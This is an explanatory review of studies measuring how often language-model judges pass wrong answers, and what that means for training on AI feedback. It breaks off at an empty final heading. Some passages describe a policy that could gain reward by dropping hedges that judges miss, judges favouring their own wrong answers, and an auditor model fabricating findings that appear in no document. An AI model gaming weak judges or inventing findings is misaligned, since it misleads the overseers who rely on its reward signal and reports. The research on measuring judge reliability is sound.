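# How often language-model judges approve wrong answers, and what this means for training on AI feedback

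## How AI judges work and how their mistakes are counted

An AI judge is a language model that grades answers, usually those of another language model. Developers use judges because human graders are slow and expensive. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) estimates that labelling by model costs less than a tenth as much as labelling by hand. Developers use the verdicts mainly to measure how good a model is and to train it. In training, the verdict becomes a reward, the number that the training procedure pushes the model to increase.

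The judging mistake that matters most here is approving a wrong answer. This inflates the model's score in an evaluation, and in training it rewards the model for the error, so the model learns to produce more like it.

### What a judge reads and what it returns

An AI judge is an ordinary language model given written instructions, some material to grade and a fixed format for its verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) described three set-ups that later work has largely kept.

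The simplest method is to score one answer at a time. The judge reads a question and an answer, writes a short explanation, and then gives a mark from 1 to 10 or, in many later studies, a pass or fail. This takes little compute because each answer needs only one reading. But Zheng and colleagues warn that these marks can miss small differences between answers and may change when a different model is the judge.

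A judge can also compare two answers to the same question and reply A, B or tie. Its verdict can depend on which answer comes first. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, pairs of very similar answers in both orders, it gave a consistent verdict only 65% of the time. The usual remedy is to ask twice with the order swapped and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. Even then, a wrong answer can win when both are wrong, because the judge is only asked which is better.

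In the remaining set-up the judge scores against a reference answer, a known correct answer that it sees beside the one to be graded. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, used a very clean version: quiz questions, a list of accepted answers, and a judge that had to reply with the single word "correct" or "incorrect". Most of the work is then a matter of comparing two texts. Somebody has to have the right answer first, though, which is a lot to ask on the hard tasks where people would most like help with grading. (The reference need not come from a person. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 solve each problem on its own and then handed it its own solution, which helps only if that solution is right.)

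*From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) also surveys judges that rank whole lists of answers or pick out the best few.

### From grading models to training them

Using language models as judges in evaluation took off with MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, from travel writing to algebra, that Zheng and colleagues published in 2023. They collected about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers from 58 people, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 85% of the time, and the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. This agreement is impressive, but it measures shared preferences rather than correctness. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that early work validated judges mainly by their correlation with human ratings, which often rested on vague instructions and inconsistent criteria.

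Training on a model's verdicts is slightly older. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, wanted a chatbot that would decline harmful requests and explain why, and they wanted to train it without paying people to label harmful answers. They took an existing technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and let a model supply the verdicts on harm. The result is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. The loop runs like this:

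1. The policy, which is the model in training, writes two answers to the same prompt.
2. The judge reads the prompt, both answers and a written principle, for example one that asks which response is less harmful. The developers record the probability that the judge gives to each option.
3. From a large pile of these verdicts (about 183,000 in *Constitutional AI*) the developers train a reward model, which can turn any single answer into a score.
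4. The policy writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely.
5. As the policy changes, its answers drift away from the ones that the judge compared, so the developers may collect fresh verdicts and train a new reward model.

Because that last step takes time, Lee and colleagues proposed a shortcut, direct RLAIF, which drops the reward model. The judge marks each new answer from 1 to 10 while training runs, and the reward is the average mark weighted by the judge's own probabilities:

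$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid y, x)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the answer and *P(i)* is the probability the judge gives to mark *i*. A judge that puts 70% on an 8 and 30% on a 6 produces a score of 7.4, which the procedure rescales to between −1 and 1.

In both versions, the policy learns only from the judge's opinion, and nothing checks answers against the facts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes AI feedback as replacing the probability that a person prefers one answer with the probability that a model does. This leaves open how well the two probabilities match and how the mismatch affects the policy. Using a model's preferences looked reasonable for harmlessness, and Bai and colleagues kept human labels for helpfulness. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), AI feedback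 has since expanded from simple preferences to rewards based on rubrics (written marking schemes) for tasks whose answers no program can check.

### Knowing what people want and knowing whether they got it

The hopeful case for AI judges starts from how well language models understand human intentions. Matthew Barnett (2023) argues in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that GPT-4 already gives sensible answers to ethical questions and generally does what its users mean. He concludes that people could soon ask a model whether an outcome is good or bad and treat its answers as an adequate "human value function", meaning about as good as an ordinary person's judgment. He offers this as a reply to researchers' long-standing worry that nobody could write down what people value in a form a machine could use. He claims only that the model can report those values, not that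 it cares about them.

In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike (2026) describes how Anthropic tests its models. One model tries to provoke bad behaviour in another, and a separate judge scores the transcript. He calls the method very imperfect but the best measure of alignment available, and he credits it with guiding real improvements during 2025.

A model can know which outcomes people prefer and still be unable to tell whether an answer is correct. A function that ranks outcomes takes the outcome as given, but a judge in a training loop sees only a piece of text and has to work out whether what it says is true. For example, any decent model knows that people prefer a bridge that stands to one that falls, but that knowledge doesn't help it check forty pages of structural calculations to find out whether a particular bridge would stand.

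*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction within grading. It proposes that a judge check first whether an answer follows the instructions, then whether it is correct, and only then whether people will like its style. For the question "What is the capital of Spain?", "Barcelona" is wrong but still better than "1+1=2", which is true but doesn't attempt the question. Understanding what people want helps a judge assess instruction-following and style, but it may not help with correctness, and a fluent, well-organised wrong answer does well on the other two criteria.

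Zheng and colleagues describe two cases in which GPT-4, acting as judge, approved wrong answers to easy problems. The first was a shopping sum whose correct total was $280, and one answer gave $295. GPT-4 wrote out the correct subtotals of $100, $90 and $90, added them up to $295 and called the answer accurate. When it solved the problem on its own, it got $280. The second was a small logic puzzle that both answers got wrong. GPT-4 called both accurate and preferred the one with the clearer explanation, though it solved this puzzle too when asked separately. So a judge can approve a wrong answer to a problem it is able to solve. These are two anecdotes about an old model, and we can't estimate from them how often this happens in 2026.

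How much the gap matters depends on the task. Whether a reply is rude or evasive is mostly visible in the reply itself, so an understanding of people may be nearly all a judge needs. But a proof with a false step in the middle can look exactly like a correct one. Meeting Barnett's standard of human-level judgment doesn't guarantee that a judge will catch such errors, because people also misjudge hard material. Tan and colleagues note that as tasks get harder, human graders may favour answers that are longer or merely sound plausible.

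Bai and colleagues wrote that AI supervision might work for very capable systems if the supervisor's ability keeps pace with that of the model it supervises, and if the supervisor stays aligned with what people intend. Leike says that current methods depend on people still being able to read and understand what models produce, and he reports little progress in 2025 on what he calls "hard fuzzy tasks". Measuring whether judges meet these conditions requires some care about what to count.

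### Four numbers

A judge that passes or fails each answer can make two kinds of mistake: it can pass a wrong answer or fail a right one. Researchers can count each kind separately if they already know which answers are right, but the literature has no common vocabulary for them. Most papers borrow "positive" and "negative" from medical testing, but which is which varies between papers. A positive is a valid answer in *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), but it is a violation that the judge should detect in the first example in *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025). Under the second definition, a "true positive rate" of 96% means that the judge catches 96% of violations. Under the first, it means that the judge passes 96% of valid answers, which doesn't show how many wrong answers it catches.

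| Term | Meaning | If "positive" means a right answer | If "positive" means an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| False approval rate | Share of wrong answers that the judge passes as right | False positive rate | False negative rate |
| Catch rate | Share of wrong answers that the judge marks as wrong | True negative rate, specificity | True positive rate, sensitivity, recall |
| False alarm rate | Share of right answers that the judge marks as wrong | False negative rate | False positive rate |
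| Balanced accuracy | Average of the judge's success on right answers and its success on wrong answers | Same | Same |

The catch rate is one minus the false approval rate. A balanced accuracy of 50% is chance level, which a judge gets by approving every answer or by flipping a coin. All figures from here on use the terms in the left-hand column, even where the original paper used different ones.

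Now take 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right. The judge passes 96% of the right ones and catches 25% of the wrong ones. (These are close to the rates that Jain and colleagues report as typical of 14 models grading feedback on students' programs.)

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 864 | 36 | 900 |
| Wrong answers | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Total | 939 | 61 | 1,000 |

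The judge is correct 889 times, an accuracy of 88.9%, but a judge that approved every answer would score 90%. Of the 939 answers it approves, 75 (8%) are wrong, which is only slightly lower than the 10% error rate among all the answers. More than half of the answers it rejects (36 of 61) are right. Its balanced accuracy is 60.5%, which is a much better description of what this judge can do.

The 8% figure is also low because most of the answers were right to begin with. On harder questions, where only 500 of the 1,000 answers are right, a judge with the same rates would approve 480 right answers and 375 wrong ones, so 44% of the answers it approved would be wrong. A low catch rate therefore does the most damage on hard tasks, where the policy fails often.

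The same rates also shrink real progress. If *x* is the true share of right answers, the share that the judge passes is

$$p = (1 - \text{false alarm rate}) \cdot x + \text{false approval rate} \cdot (1 - x)$$

so a change in *x* shows up multiplied by (1 − false alarm rate − false approval rate). Collot and colleagues derive this factor, which statisticians know as Youden's J and which equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. For the judge above it is 0.96 − 0.75 = 0.21. A model that improves by ten percentage points appears to improve by about two.

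Anyone who knows both of a judge's error rates can solve the equation for the true accuracy. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a procedure for doing this, with the error rates estimated from a sample that people have labelled. In the example, it recovers the true 90%. This correction works for evaluation, but training rewards each answer separately, and the procedure cannot identify which 75 of the 939 approved answers are wrong.

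Many papers report only overall agreement with human labels. Thakur and colleagues found judges with high agreement whose overall scores for a model were still 10 to 20 points away from the human score, which can happen when most of the errors are in the same direction. Some researchers prefer Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance and divides by the maximum possible agreement above chance. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including frontier models from early 2026, and found that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48. That kappa probably overstates the problem a little. With two equally common verdicts, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70, and part of the further drop to 0.48 presumably comes from ties, which the agreement figure leaves out. Still, kappa can be far below raw agreement,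 as with the judge in the example, which has 88.9% accuracy and a kappa of 0.25.

Collot and colleagues prefer balanced accuracy, since kappa also changes with the mix of right and wrong answers. They describe two judges for a set in which about 8% of items were violations. One caught 76% of the violations and the other caught 57%, but the second had higher plain accuracy, 90% compared with 85%, because it raised fewer false alarms on the large harmless majority. Balanced accuracy gives false alarms and false approvals equal weight, which may not suit someone training a model on the approved answers. The catch rate needs to be reported separately, because a judge can agree with the labels nine times in ten and still miss most of the errors.

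## Tests in which researchers plant an error

To measure a catch rate, researchers need answers that they know are wrong. The most direct way to get them is to take a good answer and change one thing so that it becomes wrong. Researchers then ask the judge to grade both versions, and if the altered version scores as well as the original, the judge has missed the error. Software engineers use a similar method, called mutation testing, when they put faults into a working program to see whether their automatic tests detect them. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) adapts mutation testing to judges that check what AI agents do in patients' medical records.

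Errors that models make unprompted are more realistic than planted ones, but *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) points out that they are hard to control. A natural wrong answer may contain several errors and also be badly written, so researchers can't tell which flaw lowered its score. When they plant an error, the two versions of the answer differ only in that error. The better studies also include harmless edits, such as a reworded sentence. Without them, a judge whose scores vary randomly would seem to catch many errors, because it would mark down many altered answers by chance.

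### One wrong number

In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) took the unusual step of planting errors in the source passages that came with their questions. A model then answered each question from the altered text. One question is about the basketball player Caitlin Clark and the WNBA, the American women's league.

| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | How did Clark's debut affect league attendance in 2024? |
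| Original passage | Attendance rose 48% from 2023, to 2,353,735, the highest in 22 seasons |
| Altered passage | Attendance rose 35% from 2023, to 2,353,735, the highest in 22 seasons |
| GPT-5.4's answer, written from the altered passage | Attendance rose 35% from 2023, to 2,353,735, the highest in 22 seasons |
| What the judge sees | The question, the answer and the original passage |

Researchers give the judge a fluent, specific answer in which one number is wrong. They ask whether it contains a factual error, without telling the judge that they changed the answer.

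The main results cover 275 alterations of this kind, to details such as names, dates, numbers and causes. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each wrote answers, and each judged all the answers. When an answer repeated the planted claim, the judges caught it 84.6% of the time, a false approval rate of about 15%. When an answer gave both the true and the false version, they caught the error only 66.7% of the time. A human reviewer confirmed only six of the nine apparent misses they checked, so the actual false approval rate may be a little lower.

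The judges raised few false alarms. When a model ignored the altered passage and gave the true value from memory, the judges passed the answer all 42 times. They did flag many other answers that had avoided the planted claim, but the reviewer checked 25 of these and found no false alarms. In 22 of the 25, the judge had found a real error that the researchers hadn't planted.

Selvam and Ghosh mainly wanted to know whether judges are more lenient toward answers from their own model. They found no sign of this. Judges caught errors in their own model's answers only half a percentage point less often than the other two judges did on the same answers, a difference well within the margin of error. But the errors came from altered passages, not from mistakes the models were prone to make, so the test can't show what happens when a judge and the model it grades lack the same knowledge.

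These judges were also given the source, so they mostly had to read it and compare 35% with 48%. Most judges used in training have no such source.

### Grading from memory

*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes an early and much broader test called FBI. GPT-4-Turbo wrote answers to 500 prompts and then, on request, damaged them in 22 ways, such as swapping names, reversing facts, getting sums wrong, ignoring the requested format or putting events in the wrong order. Graduate students compared each damaged answer with the original and decided whether it deserved a lower mark. The final set has 2,400 altered answers, of which 1,884 contain an error and 516 are harmless variations.

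The researchers then tried several ways of instructing the judge. These are the results for GPT-4-Turbo, with the balanced accuracy worked out from the other two columns:

| Instructions to the judge | Factual errors that went unpunished | Harmless edits that left the score alone | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a score | 67% | 83% | 58% |
| Explain, then score | 54% | 71% | 58.5% |
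| Explain and score with a rubric | 73% | 96% | 61.5% |
| Explain and score on one named criterion | 74% | 96% | 61% |
| Named criterion and rubric | 76% | 97% | 60.5% |
| Compare with a reference answer | 11% | 63% | 76% |

The rubric seems mostly to have made the judge less likely to change its score, whether or not an edit introduced an error. With a rubric, the judge let 73 to 76% of factual errors pass, compared with 54% when it only had to explain itself. But it also changed its score for only about 4% of the harmless edits, compared with 29% without a rubric. Balanced accuracy barely changes between the first five rows of the table, though it is only a rough guide here because the harmless edits come from all kinds of task and the errors in this table are factual. The rubric settings also used a scale from 1 to 3, which leaves little room for a small deduction. A scale from 1 to 5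 helped slightly.

The 11% for reference answers is not directly comparable to a rate of unchanged scores, because in that setting the researchers counted how often a wrong answer got full marks. The judge also withheld full marks from 37% of the harmless edits, so part of the improvement came from general strictness. Llama-3-70B was an extreme case. With a reference answer, it gave full marks to only 1% of the answers with factual errors, but also to only 13% of those with harmless edits.

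The miss rate varied widely with the type of error. When GPT-4-Turbo had to explain its score, it missed 23% of the planted miscalculations, 64% of the deleted facts, 75% of the events in the wrong order and 85% of the unwarranted assumptions. It also missed 44% of the errors in a category where the working was correct and only the final answer was wrong, even though catching these only required comparing the last line with the one before it.

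The judge's explanation sometimes mentioned an error that its score didn't penalise. Doddapaneni and colleagues found these cases by using another model to check the explanations whenever both versions had received the same score. Counting them as detected errors improved the results only a little. Such mentions would make no difference in training, because the policy would get the same reward as if it had made no error.

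### How much of the answer has to change

In FBI, a model planted the errors and people checked them, but Son, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, had a person plant them. They built a Korean test set, KUDGE, and selected answers from it that human graders had scored above four out of five. An annotator then introduced a false statement into each one by changing a word, a sentence or a whole paragraph. Three reviewers looked at the marked passages, and the study kept only the 54 answers that all three agreed were now false.

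GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded these answers one at a time, and the researchers read the feedback to see whether it identified the error. The figures are counts of answers:

| Size of the change | Corrupted answers | Caught by GPT-4o | Caught by Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 34 | 1 | 0 |
| Sentence | 13 | 4 | 3 |
| Paragraph | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 54 | 9 | 9 |

Both models missed 45 of the 54 errors, a catch rate of 17%, and they missed nearly every one-word change. The sample is small, and much of it concerns Korean culture, which neither model had been specially trained on. The reviewers had an easier task than the models because they knew where to look. Even so, they couldn't identify the error in another 34 corrupted answers, which were dropped from the study.

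The judges did better when they saw the corrupted answer beside the original. GPT-4o then correctly identified the error in 26 of the 54 cases and Claude in 32. GPT-4o made up a reason for its choice in 13 cases and Claude in 16. GPT-4o picked the original 36 times, so in at least ten cases it chose correctly without finding the error. Counting only which answer it picked would put its success rate at 67%, though it found fewer than half of the errors.

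Son and colleagues also tried two ready-made reward models on the same 54 pairs. One preferred the original in 23 pairs and the other in 21, no better than chance.

### Claims that go slightly too far

Many errors in scientific and technical writing are matters of degree, where a sentence claims somewhat more than the evidence supports. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (August 2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues planted errors of this sort and distinguished two ways of overclaiming. If the evidence supports the sentence "The method may improve forecasts in this river basin," a writer can widen its scope to all river basins, or strengthen its commitment by deleting "may" or adding "substantially".

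When edits are this subtle, someone has to decide which ones make a sentence wrong. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), which plants errors in medical answers, uses GPT-5.6 to check that each error is of the intended type and could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment, with further checks by software and clinicians. In an early version of Chen and colleagues' test, a model could reject edits that it judged to make no difference. It rejected all 12 of the strengthened claims in one batch, writing each time that the wording had changed but that the change did not matter. A test filtered this way would contain only errors that models can already detect. Chen and colleagues therefore had three people label every pair of sentences without knowing which one was the edited version. This left 246 meaningful edits and 96 harmless ones.

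Seven judges from different companies graded the sentences, and the study covered four domains. For each judge, the researchers set the cut-offs between verdicts so that at least 90% of harmless edits left the verdict unchanged. This makes the judges comparable, because a judge can't score well just by changing its verdict after most edits. On average, verdicts changed after 5.5% of the harmless edits (the false alarm rate) and only 31.9% of the meaningful ones (the catch rate).

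The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, detected 56.1% of the meaningful edits, while Llama 4 Scout detected 9.3%. All seven judges are small or cheap models, so the average probably understates what the strongest models of late 2026 can do. But developers who need millions of verdicts have good reason to use cheap judges.

The judges noticed 38.3% of the widened claims and 26.2% of the strengthened ones, and all seven noticed a larger share of the widened claims. The human annotators had no such difficulty, and the three of them agreed with each other about 90% of the time on both kinds of edit. Chen and colleagues had suggested a reason before they had any results. A widened claim contains a word such as "all" that signals the error, while deleting "may" leaves a fluent, confident sentence with no such signal.

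They didn't test this explanation, and their results fit it only partly:

| Edit | Kind | Noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier ("some" to "all") | Scope | 44.5% |
| Extension to a neighbouring field | Scope | 44.5% |
| Deleted condition | Commitment | 37.9% |
| One observation restated as a general rule | Scope | 35.8% |
| Wider population | Scope | 29.9% |
| Added intensifier ("substantially") | Commitment | 23.5% |
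| Deleted hedge ("may") | Commitment | 21.0% |

Judges missed deleted hedges most often, but they missed an added "substantially" nearly as often, even though the word was visible. They noticed a deleted condition more often than some of the widened claims, even though the deletion left no trace, though it was also the largest edit, which may have helped. Perhaps these judges pay attention to what a claim covers, including the conditions under which it holds, and skim over words that express degree or certainty. When the researchers afterwards regrouped the edits along these lines, the new grouping accounted for 50% of the variation between types of edit, compared with 40% for the original. With only seven types, that is weak evidence.

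Whatever the reason, a policy trained on the verdicts of such judges would lose very little reward by dropping its hedges.

### Finding one error in a whole paper

In the tests described so far, the judges checked a sentence or a short answer. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) hid errors in full machine-learning papers that a leading conference had accepted in 2025. To create the errors, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 listed each paper's main claims and rewrote passages so that one claim no longer held. The final set has 713 altered papers. The researchers checked 59 errors from each model by hand and judged 90% of Gemini's and 97% of GPT-5's to be valid scientific errors.

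Five models then read the altered papers and listed up to ten suspicious passages in each, with the most serious first. GPT-5 did best, listing the planted error in 39.1% of the papers. DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 listed it in 35.2%, and Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 20 to 23%. Each model put the planted error first in 5 to 9% of the papers.

These figures describe hard errors only. Before the test, each model that had planted errors had to search for them in a fresh session, and the researchers threw out every error it found. GPT-5 found 726 of the 1,358 errors that reached this stage, or 53%, and an earlier filter had already removed most of the errors considered too easy. So GPT-5 would presumably have found well over 39.1% of an unfiltered set. The task also differs from ordinary judging, because the models had to look for errors and never had to pass or fail a paper. The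 test included no unaltered papers, so although GPT-5 usually listed nine passages per paper, we don't know how many it would have listed for a sound one.

A model that expects to find something may invent it. *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) describes a test in which a model had to find absurd passages that the researcher had planted in a collection of documents. When the batches were large, the model returned fluent, well-organised findings that appeared in none of the documents but imitated the style of the planted passages. Someone who only counted the findings would have recorded the test as a success.

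### Bugs in programs

In 2024, OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to criticise code written by ChatGPT. Much of the training material came from planted bugs. According to Tom's Guide's *AI is better at fixing itself than with human help*, trainers put mistakes into ChatGPT's code by hand and then wrote feedback as if they had just discovered them. OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* explains that this also made the results easy to check, because the person who compared the critiques had inserted the bug and knew what a good critique should mention.

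The critics caught more of these bugs than the people OpenAI paid to review the same code. They also reported bugs that didn't exist, although CriticGPT did this less often than ordinary ChatGPT. OpenAI could have CriticGPT write longer critiques to catch more real bugs, but it then also reported more imaginary ones. A human reviewer can discard the imaginary bugs, and AIwire (2024) reports that reviewers with CriticGPT's help outperformed those without it 60% of the time. In a training loop, there is usually nobody to discard an AI judge's false reports.

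CriticGPT is one of the few systems whose developers tested it on both planted and natural errors. On natural bugs in ChatGPT's code, trainers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's in 63% of cases. But an earlier trainer had already caught each of these bugs, so the comparison leaves out bugs that people tend to overlook.

OpenAI's later work on code review turned from planted bugs to everyday use. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) present an automatic reviewer as one of several checks on code that people no longer have time to read. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) said that it reviews every code change inside OpenAI and that over 80% of developers' reactions to it are positive. The reviewer does much better with access to the whole codebase than with only the changed lines. ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review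 at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), a summary by another software company, adds that OpenAI tuned the reviewer to avoid false alarms, even if it finds fewer bugs, and that developers change their code after 52.7% of its comments.

These numbers are encouraging, but they cover only the comments the reviewer makes. They don't include the bugs it misses, because nobody knows how many there are. Estimating the catch rate requires a list of known bugs. Qodo, which sells code-review software, has such a list in its own benchmark, on which GPT-5.6 found 59% of the issues and GPT-5.5 found 61%.

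### From planted errors to real ones

A planted error gives researchers two things that are hard to get in any other way. If the verdict reliably changes, they know what caused it. They can also measure how often a judge misses each type of error. But they choose the mix of types themselves, and a judge's overall false approval rate depends on that mix:

$$F = \sum_k w_k \, m_k$$

Here *m* is the share of errors of type *k* that the judge misses, and *w* is the share of a model's real errors that are of type *k*. Planting errors can measure *m* but not *w*. In the FBI test, GPT-4-Turbo missed 25% of reasoning errors and 54% of factual ones when it explained its scores. If four-fifths of a policy's errors were reasoning errors and the rest were factual, this judge would approve about 31% of the policy's wrong answers. If the proportions were reversed, it would approve about 48%. If training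 gradually removed the types of error that the judge catches, the remaining errors would be mostly of the types that it misses, and *F* would rise although the judge hadn't changed.

The formula also assumes that a planted error is as easy to catch as a natural one of the same type, which is doubtful. A planted error may be easier to catch because the rest of the answer is still correct and may contradict it. When a model makes its own mistake, it usually builds the rest of the answer on it, so the answer is consistent. Selvam and Ghosh avoided this problem by altering the source and letting the model write the whole answer from it. A natural error may also come from a misconception that the judge shares, which planting can't easily reproduce. But planted errors can be harder to catch than natural ones if researchers discard the easy ones, as Xi and colleagues did.

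There is little direct evidence about which effect is larger. *When Auditors Fabricate* cites a 2025 test on 83 published papers with errors serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction. No frontier model found more than 21.1% of these errors, and for every model, at most 6.1% of the problems it reported matched a known error. GPT-5 caught a higher share of planted errors, 39.1%, even with the easy ones removed, but that was a different test with different scoring, so the gap may mean little.

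## Tests on answers and programs whose correctness is known

Instead of planting errors, researchers can collect the ones that models make on their own. They have models answer a set of questions, establish independently which answers are right, and then ask a judge to grade the answers without telling it which are right. The errors then occur in the proportions in which those models make them.

Researchers can establish correctness by paying experts to mark each answer, by comparing the final result with an answer key, or by running a program on test inputs. Experts can mark long written answers, but they are expensive and sometimes disagree. Keys and tests are cheap to apply, but a key doesn't cover the steps behind the result, and tests miss any bug that their inputs don't trigger. Comparison with a key can also reject correct answers. When Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench, their automatic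 checker rejected some correct answers over small differences in formatting, so they also had GPT-4o-mini check every answer and dropped those where the two verdicts differed.

### Questions the judge can't answer itself

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025, revised April 2026) tested whether a judge can grade answers to questions that it would get wrong. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full solutions, spending about an hour on each. One asks how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts under an international accounting standard.

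Krumdick and colleagues added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, which came with reference answers written by GPT-4. They found that 15 of the 40 references were wrong or inconsistent (a right final answer with invalid reasoning) and corrected them before continuing. MT-Bench grades these categories against the original references by default, so many earlier evaluations had presumably relied on them.

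Six models each answered all 200 questions, giving 1,200 answers. Three annotators checked each answer against the correct solution and failed it if any part was wrong. For the finance questions, the annotators were the professionals who had written them. The researchers left out the 14% of answers on which the annotators reached no clear verdict. Five of the six models then served as judges. Because the annotators had marked these models' own answers, the researchers knew which questions each judge could answer.

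The measure of agreement between the judge and the experts is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose the experts pass 60% of answers and the judge passes 80%. By chance they would agree 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of the time. If they actually agree 78% of the time, kappa is (0.78 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) = 0.5.

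These are the kappas for GPT-4o, the best of the six models on the finance questions:

| Task | Could GPT-4o answer the question? | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Expert's answer as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two answers | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Choose between two answers | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Pass or fail one answer | Yes | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
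| Pass or fail one answer | No | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

When GPT-4o judged pairs using its own answer as the reference, its agreement (kappa) fell from 0.86 on questions it could answer to 0.16 on those it couldn't. If we ignore ties, it picked the right answer 93% of the time on the first group and 58% on the second. The rows for pairs are the safer comparison because every pair has exactly one right answer. Single answers are more often wrong on hard questions, and kappa changes with the mix of right and wrong answers.

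Two other judges also dropped sharply on the same measure, Llama 3.3 70B from 0.86 to 0.35 and Phi-4 from 0.88 to −0.08, which is slightly worse than guessing. Newer models have replaced all five judges, which date from 2024, so the exact figures are out of date. Newer models can answer more questions, but every model still has some it can't answer.

The drop may occur because the judge lacks the knowledge it needs, or because the questions it fails are harder, with errors that any judge would struggle to see. The last column of the table is evidence against one version of the second explanation. Once GPT-4o had the expert's answer, it graded pairs almost as well on the questions it had failed (0.83) as on the others (0.92), so the wrong answers weren't especially hard to recognise with a reference. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) also describes models that, when given a reference, accurately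 judged answers to questions they had first got wrong.

But a reference would help whether one judge lacks the knowledge or the question is hard for every judge, so this result doesn't show which is responsible. Telling them apart would require comparing judges that can and can't answer the same question. Krumdick and colleagues came close by looking only at questions GPT-4o could answer, which removes the hardest ones. Without a reference, kappa on these questions was still 0.56 where the judge had answered correctly and 0.22 where it hadn't. But weaker judges account for more of the second group, and they may be worse at grading in general.

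I expect both explanations are partly true, and there is a third. When a judge has answered a question wrongly, its own answer is among the wrong answers it grades, and Krumdick and colleagues found that judges passed their own wrong answers more often than other models'. Each explanation implies that the judge is least reliable on the questions that a policy of similar ability most often gets wrong, so it matters little for training which one is right.

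Kranti and Vajjala (2026) later repeated the comparison in other languages in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*. They first tested each judge's knowledge of the task, then varied whether and where the prompt included a reference answer. Across three languages, judges without a reference tended to give credit to wrong answers. Adding the reference reversed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and when they compared a subset with human annotations, the annotations generally matched the changed verdicts. The researchers recommend testing any judge on a sample with references before using it without them.

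### JudgeBench in 2024 and in 2026

Tan and colleagues had already built a test on the idea that a model which can't reliably answer a question will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. They had GPT-4o answer exam questions, logic puzzles, competition mathematics problems and programming problems several times each. They kept only the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and paired a right answer with a wrong one. This gave 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on programming. Because GPT-4o wrote both answers, the judge couldn't rely on differences in style between models.

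Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders, and choosing a different answer when the order changed counted as a failure. Many strong models of 2024, including GPT-4o, did only slightly better than random guessing. Tan and colleagues acknowledged that the set might be unusually hard for GPT-4o, since it consists of questions that GPT-4o answered unreliably.

Current judges score much higher on this test. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports 71.7% for GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, and 90.9% for GPT-5.4, with GPT-6 Astra tied for the best score. For these figures, the judges saw each pair only once, which is more lenient than the original scoring, but they also gave no written explanation and mostly ran at low reasoning effort. *JudgeProfile* (2026) lists 93.5% for the open-weight model Kimi K3 but only 71.4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so not all recent models score well.

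This is real progress, and it is also what Tan and colleagues' idea predicts. The questions were at the edge of GPT-4o's ability, and the best models of 2026 can answer most of them. An equally hard test for GPT-6 Astra would need pairs of its own right and wrong answers, on questions where it is unreliable. (The pairs have also been public since 2024, so newer models may have seen some of them in training.)

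Li and colleagues also collected 600 judgements on longer free text, again without a reference. Every language-model judge they tested performed close to chance but was still confident. Even on pairs, GPT-6 Astra stated a confidence of at least 0.9 for between 25 and 41% of its mistakes, so a developer who kept only confident verdicts would still keep many wrong ones.

### A current judge and a computed answer key

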